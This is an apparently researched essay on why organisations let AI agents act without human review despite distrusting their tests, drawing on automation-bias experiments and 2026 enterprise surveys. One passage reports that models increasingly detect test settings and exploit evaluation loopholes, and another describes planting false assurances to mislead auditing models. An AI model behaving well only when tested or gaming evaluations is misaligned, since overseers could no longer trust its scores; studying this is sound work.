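# Automation bias and the autonomy-assurance gap: why organisations grant AI systems more autonomy than they trust their tests to support

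## Autonomy, assurance and automation bias: the ideas needed

AI agents are software systems, usually built around a language model, that can edit code, send messages and change records as well as answer questions. An organisation that uses an agent must decide which actions need a person's approval first, and it usually relies on tests of the agent's behaviour to justify letting it act alone. The autonomy-assurance gap is the difference between the autonomy an organisation has granted a system and the autonomy that the evidence about that system would support. Much of the older research relevant to this gap concerns automation bias, which is people's tendency to follow automated output without checking it, or to miss problems because the system did not flag them.

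Suppose an online retailer runs an agent that maintains its billing software. The agent writes a change, such as a new way to calculate refunds, and an automated evaluation runs the changed software through 400 recorded customer cases. A second language model scores the results. If the score clears a threshold, the change goes into production, the live system that customers use, without an engineer reading it first. The engineers have little confidence in this evaluation, because twice this year a change that passed it overcharged customers, but they still let the agent release changes this way.

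Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reported that 32% of the agent-deploying organisations in an August survey already let certain low-risk agents or changes through on evaluation results alone. Of those that test before deployment, 61% had seen something pass its tests and then fail in front of customers.

The retailer's evaluation is a release gate, a check that a change must pass before it takes effect. The Decoder's *Corporate AI agents use simple workflows with human oversight* describes a common design in which a language model scores each output and a person reviews those with low scores. Most teams that use a model as judge also keep some additional human review. Without it, a person would recheck sound changes that the model scored low but not faulty changes that it scored high.

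### Autonomy

Autonomy is how much a system may do without a person approving the action first. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat it as a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every step, and a weak one can have high autonomy on a simple, well-bounded task. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, instead describe autonomy as a capacity to operate without external guidance, in a survey of a field that has no standard definition even of "agent". The autonomy-assurance gap concerns the permission that a person grants a system and can withdraw, rather than the software's capacity to operate unguided.

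Feng and colleagues arrange autonomy in five levels, each named after the role left to the user. Applied to the billing agent, they look like this:

| Level | User's role | What the billing agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests code on request; the engineer plans and directs the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and takes on some tasks; the engineer can edit the plan or take over at any time |
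| 3 | Consultant | Plans and writes the whole change, stopping to ask for the engineer's preferences and expertise |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone and asks for approval only in risky cases that someone has specified, such as changes to card payments |
| 5 | Observer | Makes the change and reports it afterwards; the engineer monitors |

Such ladders are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remotely operated undersea vehicles, and to the levels of driving automation that regulators and carmakers use.

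The retailer's agent is at level 4 when a low score calls in an engineer, and at level 5 whenever a change passes. Its level could be different under Feng and colleagues' definitions, because they allow the "user" to be another AI system. An agent that waits for a second model's approval could then count as closely supervised even though no human is involved. For the autonomy-assurance gap, only a person's approval counts, because the judging model also needs assurance.

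An agent's autonomy level also leaves out what it can access. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs all day unattended but can only call a calculator, so it has high autonomy and very little ability to act. How much evidence an agent needs depends on both its autonomy and its ability to act.

### Verification, validation, evaluation and assurance

Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification fits the real use. Suppose the retailer's specification gives customers 30 days to claim a refund, and the agent's code applies that limit correctly. The code passes verification. But if the retailer also sells in a country whose law gives customers 60 days, the code fails validation, and further testing against the specification will not reveal the fault.

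AI developers use "evaluation" to mean a test of a system's behaviour on chosen tasks, usually scored automatically. They rely on evaluations because an agent built on a language model seldom has a full specification. For example, nobody can write down the correct response to every billing dispute, so a team might test the agent on 400 of them. The team must then infer how the agent will handle other disputes, and the score alone does not justify that inference.

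Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence and argument, that a system is acceptable for a given use. In safety-critical industries, engineers set out the argument in an assurance case. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, cites a definition that ties such a case to one application in one environment, so evidence that an agent handles refunds well would not support using it for payroll. According to Bloomfield, even when software has been mathematically proved correct, someone still has to establish that the models behind the proof fit the world and consider how doubts about the tools affect the result. Bloomfield also warns that people can collect evidence without understanding it. For example, passing scores that no engineer at the retailer could explain would give the retailer little assurance.

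In safety engineering, the more harm a failure could do, the more evidence is required. For example, if the retailer will accept an average loss of £1 per change and a bad change costs £1,000 to put right, it can tolerate one bad change in 1,000. If a bad change costs £1 million, it can tolerate only one in a million, and it needs far more evidence to show that the rate is that low. Safety standards for aircraft and industrial plant apply the same reasoning through graded requirements.

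Liu and colleagues apply the rule to AI agents. Their framework scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including its authority to act, the number of people a failure could reach and how easily someone could undo the damage. An agent goes in the highest of three risk tiers if it scores 3 on any dimension or has level 5 autonomy. Averaging the scores could hide a serious hazard, since an agent with eleven 1s and one 3 averages only 1.17. The lowest tier calls for measures such as documentation and audit logs, the middle tier adds measures such as a kill switch, and the highest calls for third-party validation. The billing agent, whose failures would reach the public, belongs in the highest tier. The cut-offs are a matter of judgement, and none of the twelve dimensions measures how good the agent's tests are.

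### Reliability, validity and trust

Discussions of "trust in AI" often conflate three quantities that can vary independently. System reliability is how often the agent's changes are sound. Test validity is how well a pass or a fail predicts whether a change will work in real use. Trust is how much people believe the test.

Take three teams whose agents each write 1,000 changes and, to keep the arithmetic simple, assume that no test ever rejects a sound change.

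| Team | Faulty changes written | Faults the test catches | Changes released | Faulty changes released | Trust in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 1,000 | 10 (1.0%) | High |
| B | 200 | 190 | 810 | 10 (1.2%) | Low |
| C | 200 | 40 | 960 | 160 (16.7%) | High |

Team A has a good agent and a worthless test, and credits the test for the agent's record. If a supplier replaces the underlying model with a worse one, nothing will stop the extra faults. Team B has a poor agent and an excellent test, but its engineers remember the ten faults that got through and no longer trust the test's results. Team C trusts a test that misses four faults in five. Teams A and B release the same number of faulty changes, so a team cannot tell whether its test works by counting failures in production alone. It also needs to know how many faults the test caught.

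A consistent score does not prove that a test is valid, either. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could get the same high score every time, but that score would not reliably predict how it behaves with customers.

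Surveys of the gap mostly measure trust. In a survey that Machine Learning Times summarised, only one respondent in twenty fully trusted automated evaluation, and the most common complaint was that the evaluations lacked validity, meaning that they did not match real-world outcomes. Trust is an imperfect stand-in for what the evidence supports. Team A would report no gap even though its test is useless, while team B, whose test is good, would report a wide one.

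### Automation bias and complacency

What people believe about a machine is separate from how much they rely on it, and they can rely on it too much or too little. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give an example of each. When an automated navigation system on the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so lost part of their benefit.

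Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows automated output that is wrong. For example, an engineer at the retailer might notice an odd tax calculation but release the change because the evaluation passed. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the automation did not flag it. If the fault affects a currency that none of the 400 test cases includes, no alert appears and the engineer does not look for it.

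Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of an automated system that usually works. For example, an engineer might stop opening the log after 200 clean releases. Automation bias concerns the judgement a person reaches rather than their attention, but complacency and bias overlap in practice because someone who has stopped looking will make errors of omission.

Automation bias can stem from interfaces and organisations as well as from individual weakness. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes from one case study that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among users as highly trained as pilots. Another case study, on the US Army's Patriot missile system and the Navy's AEGIS combat system, examines the role of organisational policies and procedures.

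Policy matters even more at the retailer. Its engineers doubt the evaluation, but a change that passes goes live without human review, so there is no reviewer whose judgement could be biased. Someone had already decided to rely on the evaluation when they removed the approval step.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

*Humans and Automation*, a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley, provides terms for that earlier decision. It sorts people's dealings with automation into four categories, including use and misuse. Use is when operators voluntarily switch automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead to poor monitoring and biased decisions.

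False alarms commonly cause disuse, which is the neglect or underuse of automation. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose 10 changes in 1,000 are faulty, and a test flags 9 of them along with 5% of the 990 sound ones. Engineers then receive about 59 alerts, about 50 of them false, and may well start to ignore every alert, including the nine correct ones.

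Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. When designers or managers leave an engineer with nothing to do but watch a log of successful releases, they have created a job that invites complacency.

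The blog post *Blood on the Tracks*, drawing on the accident report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, recounts that Washington's Metrorail had decided to run trains automatically in all but emergencies. The stated reason was that some drivers braked too hard and flattened the wheels. Drivers could not switch to manual control without permission from controllers, who had little discretion to give it, so a driver might distrust the automation completely and still have no authority to overrule it. Safety in bad weather then depended on the control centre sending each train a lower speed limit. In January 1996 a train that should have received such a limit overran a station and struck a parked train, killing its driver.

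Abuse therefore links the psychology of individuals to the conduct of organisations, though the category has to be broadened somewhat to cover AI agents. Parasuraman and Riley were describing managers who neglect the effect of automation on the operator. A company that relies on a doubtful test when it lets an agent act may have no operator left, and it neglects the quality of its evidence instead.

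There are four competing explanations for why organisations grant AI systems more autonomy than they trust their tests to support. The first is deference to automation, in which people rely on automated output even where they would question it if asked, and so treat a passing score as sufficient. The second is organisational habituation, in which each release that goes well makes weak checking seem more normal, until the official test is a formality. The third is economic, in that checking takes the company time and money now, while much of the harm from a failure comes later and falls on other people. The fourth is that the autonomy is justified, because a company can limit, detect and reverse an agent's mistakes cheaply enough that it does not need a test it fully trusts.

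## How large the gap is: surveys and usage data

VentureBeat, a technology news site, surveyed companies in June, July and August 2026 about how much they let AI agents do without human approval and how much they trust their tests. In June, 66% of respondents said that their organisations let agents put some software changes into production without human review, or were building systems to allow it within a year. Only 5% fully trusted automated evaluation. By August, the 66% had fallen to 47%. Other organisations' surveys give widely different figures for how many companies let agents act alone, partly because their definitions differ.

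### The VentureBeat surveys

VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* gives the June results, from 157 people at organisations with 100 or more employees. VentureBeat asked whether each organisation would let an autonomous agent put a code or system change into production based only on automated evaluation results. 34% already allowed this for low-risk agents, 33% were building towards it within twelve months, and 22% ruled it out for the foreseeable future. In the past year, half had released an agent or feature that passed their evaluations and then failed a customer, for example by giving a wrong answer or breaking a workflow.

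In July, 108 companies took part. The share that fully trusted automated evaluation rose to 13%, according to *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake* (2026), a summary by the customer-experience consultancy Renascence. The share whose main complaint was that tests matched real-world results poorly fell from 29% to 19%. But failures were as common as before, with 49% of companies reporting at least one.

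Most of the rise in trust came from companies that had not suffered such a failure, according to VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*. As with team A, not having had a failure is a weak reason to trust a test. Companies that had suffered a failure trusted the tests much less but were moving faster towards removing human review. One possible reason is that companies that use agents heavily have more failures and also give their agents more autonomy.

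The 140 respondents in August were more cautious than those in July. Among those whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, Plumb reported, 56% allowed unreviewed changes or were building towards them, down from 75% in July. The share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%. Plumb notes that the survey came before Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published a September essay calling for slower development of the most advanced AI, so the essay cannot explain the change.

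### Comparing June, July and August

The June headline figure of 66% is not directly comparable with July's 75% or August's 56%. The July and August figures leave out organisations that have no autonomous agents, while the June figure appears to include them. VentureBeat split the June answers by company size and got 70% for 57 respondents at larger organisations and 64% for 100 at smaller ones. Together these groups make up all 157 respondents, and their weighted average is the headline 66%. The June figure should therefore be compared with the August figure for all 140 respondents.

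| Changes released on automated evaluation alone | June, all respondents | August, all respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Already allow for low-risk agents or changes | 34% | 27% |
| Building towards it within 12 months | 33% | 20% |
| Both together (after rounding) | 66% | 47% |
| Rule it out for the foreseeable future | 22% | 35% |
| Everyone else (in August, no autonomous agents or unsure) | about 12% | 18% |

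If the 12% in June's last row were all organisations without autonomous agents, the June share among organisations with agents was about 75%, the same as in July. The apparent rise between June and July could therefore be due entirely to the change in which organisations were counted.

The 19-point fall between June and August is harder to dismiss, because chance alone would seldom produce a difference of more than about 11 points in random samples of this size. The proportion of respondents with the final say on AI purchases rose from 44% to 53% between July and August, but this should have raised the August figure, because these decision-makers were more permissive than the average respondent in both months. Among them, the share allowing or building towards unreviewed changes fell from 88% to 61%.

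However, each month's sample was a separate, self-selected group of VentureBeat's readers and panel members, and the groups may have differed in ways that job titles do not capture. For example, use of OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% in July to 59% in August. Adoption is unlikely to have grown that much in a month, so part of the change in both answers probably reflects who responded.

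Most of the fall from June to August was in plans rather than in practice. The share building towards unreviewed changes dropped by 13 points, while the share already allowing them dropped by 7, which is small enough to be due to chance. Companies seem to have become less keen to grant new permissions, but there is little sign that they withdrew existing ones.

### What the answers measure

The 5% figure for full trust comes from a question about which limitation most reduces trust in automated evaluations. Anyone who named a limitation counted as not fully trusting the evaluations. An engineer who relies on a test every day but can name one flaw in it would be among the 95%.

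Some of the limitations also matter more than others for a release decision. Poor alignment with real-world outcomes, which 29% of respondents chose as their main complaint in June, is directly relevant to that decision. Another 21% chose bias or inconsistency, and 18% chose a lack of explainability. But 17% chose data leakage or privacy problems in the evaluation process, which have little to do with whether a test catches faults.

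VentureBeat's *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap* (2026) describes confidence in automated testing as "collapsing". The June survey could not show that, because VentureBeat had rewritten its questions that month and so had no earlier figure to compare. July's rise to 13% is also modest, from about 8 respondents to about 14.

The failure figures are similarly hard to compare. June's 50% is a share of all respondents, including the 8% who ran no tests before deployment, while Plumb gives August's 61% only for organisations that test. Without the 8%, June's figure is 54%, and the increase from there to 61% could be due to chance.

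All three surveys count companies that had at least one failure in a year, so they do not give the proportion of changes that fail. Suppose a company releases 700 changes a year, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of passing its tests and then failing a customer. The company has about an even chance of at least one such failure. A company that releases ten changes a year would have the same chance if nearly 7% of its changes failed this way. The surveys show that changes can pass their tests and still fail, but a company with good tests and a company with poor ones could give the same answer. A person may also have approved the faulty change in some cases.

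The permission to release changes without review is also narrow. Companies grant it for specific agents or changes that they consider low-risk, and each company sets its own definition of low-risk. Many have few agents that could make much use of it. VentureBeat's *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up* reports a separate June survey of 101 organisations, in which 71% said that a quarter or fewer of their deployed "agents" could complete multi-step work on their own. The article describes most of the other "agents" as chatbots.

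A company might reasonably rely on a weak test if it could spot and correct bad changes soon after release. But in June, 51% of organisations monitored only whether their agents were working, by tracking things like speed, cost and error messages. Only 23% ran live automated checks on whether the agents' answers were right. The first group's monitoring would not flag an agent that gave a customer the wrong refund quickly and without an error message. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported a similar weakness among IT professionals, 62% of whom used agents to diagnose outages, while 56% could not measure the quality of the agents' output.

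### Surveys by other organisations

The largest of the other surveys suggests that unsupervised AI is already common. Vanson Bourne, a market research firm, questioned 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Between 54% and 59%, depending on the type of AI, said that the AI their teams used could act within defined rules without routine review, or finish whole processes without human approval (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*). 87% also said that their organisation needed a better way to approve, monitor and control AI. Pogorelec does not name a sponsor for the survey, but quotes the chief executive of Avanade, a technology consultancy.

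These figures cover much more than AI agents. They include robotic process automation, software that follows fixed rules to do routine office tasks, which companies ran unattended long before language models. Wanting better controls is also not the same as distrusting a test. Many respondents wanted faster approvals, and 91% of those who did also wanted more effective ones.

Companies sometimes withdraw autonomy after granting it. Sinch, which sells customer-messaging services, surveyed 2,527 senior decision-makers in ten countries. According to *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents*, 74% had rolled back or shut down a customer-facing agent after deployment, most often because it exposed customer data. A rollback suggests that the company's checks before launch were inadequate, but also that someone noticed the problem and acted. The rate was 81% among organisations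 with the most mature governance, perhaps because they are better at noticing problems. In 16% of cases, one reason for the rollback was that the company could not work out what had gone wrong.

Other surveys found that companies gave AI agents very little autonomy. In May 2026 PYMNTS Intelligence, the research arm of a payments news site, surveyed 60 senior technology executives at American companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reports that all the wholesalers, 90% of the retailers and 85% of the construction firms limited agents to looking up information. No company fully allowed autonomous action. Only 5% of retailers let agents carry out actions, and they required human approval. If the sample was split equally among the three sectors, that 5% is one company.

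In July 2025, the research arm of Harvard Business Review surveyed 603 business and technology leaders, with sponsorship from the automation company Workato and Amazon Web Services (Lichtenberg, 2025, *HBR*). Only 6% fully trusted agents to run core business processes on their own. Another 43% trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks, and 39% restricted them to supervised or non-core work. Most of these companies distrusted agents and limited them accordingly, which is the opposite of an autonomy-assurance gap.

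Two other surveys also found limited autonomy. Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, found in its own survey that people verify 69% of agents' decisions and that only 13% of organisations rely exclusively on fully autonomous agents. Researchers led by Melissa Pan surveyed more than 300 teams that run agents in production. *Enterprise agents struggle to reach production or find adoption* (2025) reports that they found 68% of the agents took fewer than ten steps before needing a person. The researchers also found that developers responded to doubts about reliability by building simpler agents, so some developers were limiting autonomy to what they could check.

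The Vanson Bourne and PYMNTS results disagree even though both surveyed large companies. Part of the difference comes from the broader range of software in the Vanson Bourne survey. Part may also come from who answered. PYMNTS asked senior executives about access rights, which are a matter of official policy, while Vanson Bourne's respondents described what their own teams used. Official policy may be stricter than practice, and 32% of Vanson Bourne's respondents believed that people in their company used AI in ways its compliance team would not approve. VentureBeat's results differ from PYMNTS's because VentureBeat asked about software changes, which a company can test before release and often undo afterwards, and because technology companies were the largest group in its June sample.

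### Usage data from Anthropic

Surveys depend on what respondents know and are willing to report. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) instead analysed records of how people used the company's Claude models in late 2025 and early 2026. Part of the study concerns Claude Code, a coding agent that by default asks the user to approve each action.

The researchers measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. The median was about 45 seconds and hardly changed, but the length exceeded by only one stretch in 1,000 rose from about 25 minutes at the start of October 2025 to more than 45 minutes by early January. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to more limited work tasks. These longest stretches show what the most ambitious users were doing, but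 little about typical use.

Experienced users gave the agent more freedom. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that people stop approving every step and start watching for trouble. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

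These figures compare users with different amounts of experience, so they do not show that the average user became more permissive between October and January. They also do not prove that experience makes a person more permissive, because people who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before their 750th session, leaving users who were more trusting from the start.

The study also covers 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message. About 73% of the calls appeared to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls for the simplest tasks to 67% for the most complex.

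Claude classified the calls, and it sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. The true share is therefore probably lower, although some companies may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it. A person who approves every request without reading it would also count as involved.

Anthropic concludes that there is a gap in the opposite direction, because its models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours about half of the time. The longest stretches of work in Claude Code lasted only about 42 minutes. But a 50% success rate is far too low for a company to let an agent release changes alone. Anthropic also acknowledges that the two figures are not directly comparable, since METR's measures how long a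 task would take a person and the other measures how long the agent runs.

Anthropic's data on how its own staff use Claude Code is better evidence that people had good reason to grant autonomy. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This suggests that people stepped in less because the agent was doing better. However, Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded, and Anthropic's staff know far more about Claude's weaknesses than most customers do.

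### Size and direction of the gap

None of these surveys examined the companies' tests, so they can only help estimate how many companies grant autonomy based on tests they doubt. Two separate percentages are not enough for that estimate, because they don't show how many companies gave both answers. In June, for example, 66% of VentureBeat's respondents allowed unreviewed changes or were building towards them, while 26% expected spending to grow most on human review and 16% on automated evaluation. VentureBeat calls this a contradiction, but the answers could come from different companies, or from companies that automate low-risk changes and review the rest more carefully.

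In June, 34% of companies already allowed unreviewed changes and 5% fully trusted automated evaluation. At least 29% therefore allowed such changes without fully trusting the tests, even if every company in the 5% was also in the 34%. Including companies that planned to allow unreviewed changes raises the minimum to 61%. In August, 27% allowed them, so the minimum was 14% if full trust was still at July's level of 13%.

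Among VentureBeat's respondents, between about one in seven and one in three already rely on tests they do not fully trust when they let agents release some low-risk changes. The share among all companies is probably lower, because people whose companies use agents are more likely to answer a survey about testing them.

With a stricter definition of the gap, the minimum falls to zero. The companies that allowed unreviewed changes could have included all or none of the 29% whose main complaint in June was that tests matched real-world outcomes poorly. Some overlap is likely, because the July results show that companies that had suffered failures trusted the tests less and were also moving faster towards autonomy.

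The evidence on whether the gap is growing is weaker. VentureBeat's claim in June that autonomy was rising faster than assurance relied heavily on companies' plans, and by August fewer companies had such plans. But in *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), a survey by Deloitte, which advises companies on adopting AI, 61% of business leaders expected most agents to be generally autonomous within four years, with people overseeing them. The gap would widen only if tests improved more slowly than autonomy grew. VentureBeat's failure figures, the nearest thing to a measure of test quality in these surveys, showed no improvement between June and August, but each covers the previous twelve months, so they would be slow to show any.

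## The view that people defer to automation

On this view, the autonomy-assurance gap begins when engineers treat a passing score as conclusive in their work, even though they can list the evaluation's faults when asked. Human review then catches few problems, so managers see little to lose by removing it.

### How deference develops

Suppose the online retailer still requires an engineer to approve each billing change that passes the automated evaluation. One passing change in 100 is faulty and a careful reading takes half an hour, so the engineer spends about 50 hours reading for each fault. The remaining 99 readings only confirm the score. Other work has deadlines and visible results, so the engineer shifts attention to it. After a few months the engineer reads only the changes that look unusual, and later just glances at the score before clicking "approve", which leaves the automated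 evaluation as the only check.

Managers then see 400 approvals in a row and may conclude that review is a waste of time. But those approvals could mean either that the changes were sound or that the engineer wasn't reading them. If the managers drop the approval step, they turn the engineer's habit of approving nearly everything into company policy, even though nobody has decided that the evaluation is good enough.

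Reliable automation encourages people to defer to it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, in a 2010 review of research on complacency and automation bias, explained both through attention. The US National Transportation Safety Board drew on their work when it investigated a fatal crash involving one of Uber's self-driving test cars. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), adds that people are worse at detecting failures in a system that seldom fails.

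### Experiments with students and pilots

Some of the clearest figures come from a research programme that the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier ran in the 1990s. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights on a computer. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and four gauges, and they had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Skitka told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges were always right. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

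| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, out of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Correct responses, out of the 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses, out of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The students without the aid caught nearly all of the six unannounced events, so these were not hard to see. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none, even though the map or gauges in front of them contradicted the instructions.

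Even so, the aid improved the students' overall results. With it, each student gave about 11 more correct responses on the events where it was right and about six fewer on those where it was wrong. If students had kept relying on it as much, it would have stopped being useful once it was wrong on about one event in five.

Skitka then tested several remedies on another 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Having a second crew member made no difference to either kind of error. Neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction, or telling students during training that they must verify every instruction. Students who were taught about automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions, 2.59 out of six compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. But they missed as many unannounced events as the others, and in those cases nothing prompted them to check.

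Professional pilots made similar errors. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits on simulated flights where they could make either kind of error. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which a cockpit display showed a false engine fire warning. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, even though researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire.

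That result has other possible explanations. Aviation Today suggests that a pilot who has not been following events closely may doubt their own grasp of the situation before doubting the computer. Leaving a burning engine running is also far more dangerous than shutting down a healthy one, so a pilot might reasonably act on weak evidence. But acting without checking the other indicators is harder to justify when there is time to check them.

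### Doctors and AI advice

Medical experiments have produced some of the largest effects. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

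The higher figures come from cases where the radiologists had a correct suggestion, so the fall overstates the harm compared with working unaided. In a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, incorrect AI advice made accuracy significantly lower than it was with no advice, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. The review also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify, and that explanations do not consistently help and can increase trust in wrong answers. This matters for AI agents because a long code change with a fluent explanation is hard to verify.

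The evidence on language models is more mixed. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) reports a sign of overreliance in a randomised study where doctors received a model's suggestions while they were still questioning the patient. By contrast, a 2024 trial with 50 doctors, recounted in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, suggests that they used the model too little. Doctors with access to a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

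Another trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), looked for deference in a real clinic by comparing the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment with those of doctors who did not. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, and they did not differ significantly in areas such as diagnosis, test ordering and treatment. The doctors therefore do not appear to have copied the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But the comparison could miss deference where a doctor would have reached the chatbot's conclusion anyway. Experiments that deliberately include wrong advice are better at detecting deference, although they may contain far more errors than doctors would see in practice.

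### West Point cadets and the public

If training makes people much less deferential, automation bias is a weaker explanation for what experienced engineers do. In 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. Each person had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, which they were told came from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

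In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds in which it was wrong, the estimated rates from the researchers' statistical model are about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

Skill may explain part of the difference. In the practice rounds, the public averaged only 52%, against the 50% expected from guessing, while the cadets averaged 77%. People who do little better than guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap between the groups remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are only a rough measure of skill. The cadets also did the task three years after the public, when AI tools were more familiar.

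Both groups kept their first answer despite correct AI advice in about 45% of the easier rounds. The researchers call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice. The 45% figure is a weak measure of reluctance because the number of rounds suggests that it includes people whose first answer already agreed with the advice.

Two other results complicate the idea that people defer to machines in particular. Both groups switched almost as often on a human analyst's advice as on an AI system's, so the experiment partly measured deference to advice in general. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested rather than still being tested (8.5% compared with 4.6%), while the public's rates hardly differed. The cadets' response is sensible if claims about testing are true, but a company with a poor evaluation could mislead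 such people by telling them that an agent had passed it.

### AI systems as reviewers

A company might try to avoid human deference by giving the review to a second AI system. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested how language models audit code for security flaws when they also receive notes from a static analyser, a tool that inspects code without running it. The study covered 916 pairs of functions, each consisting of a function with a real flaw and its repaired version. In the notes, the researchers planted false assurances that a missing safety check was present and false alarms that a check in the repaired code was missing. The auditing model had the code, so it could verify either claim.

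False assurances reduced the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy and often improved it, because the model searched for the supposedly missing check and found it. Seven new models from four suppliers showed the same overall asymmetry.

A passing evaluation score for a faulty change resembles a false assurance. If the retailer gives a second model that score along with the code, the model may be less likely to find the fault than if it saw only the code. Liu and Gao found that prompt instructions did not reliably reduce deference, much as Skitka's instruction to verify did not help her students. Checking each note in a separate step and then showing the auditor which notes were false recovered 12 percentage points of accuracy for one model. The improvement for another model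 was smaller and could have been due to chance.

The similarity to human behaviour does not imply the same cause. A language model does not get bored after 200 clean releases or have a backlog of other work, so the account based on effort and attention cannot explain its errors. But the result for the company is the same, because one of its two checks relies on the other and both can miss the same fault.

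### Deference alongside distrust

The main objection to this view is that automation bias should come with high trust, but few respondents in VentureBeat's surveys fully trusted automated evaluation. Companies whose tests had missed a failure trusted automated evaluation even less, yet were moving faster towards removing human review. If people rely on tests because they trust them, these companies should have been moving more slowly.

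One reply is that people's behaviour can differ from the trust they report. Skitka's students thought that the aid announced about 81% of events and that about 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure for both was 94%. Yet they still followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions. By their estimates, the aid failed on roughly a third of events, so relying on it this heavily would have left them worse off than having no aid. However, they gave these estimates after the flights, and some may have noticed the errors too late to change their behaviour.

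Students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions did tend to follow fewer of them (correlation −0.44). Skitka's text describes this relationship the other way round, but the figures in the table are clear. Students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the map and gauges followed more of its wrong instructions, a stronger correlation (0.66). With only 39 students, neither figure is precise. They suggest that an engineer who doubts the evaluation may still stop checking if reviewing changes no longer feels like the engineer's job.

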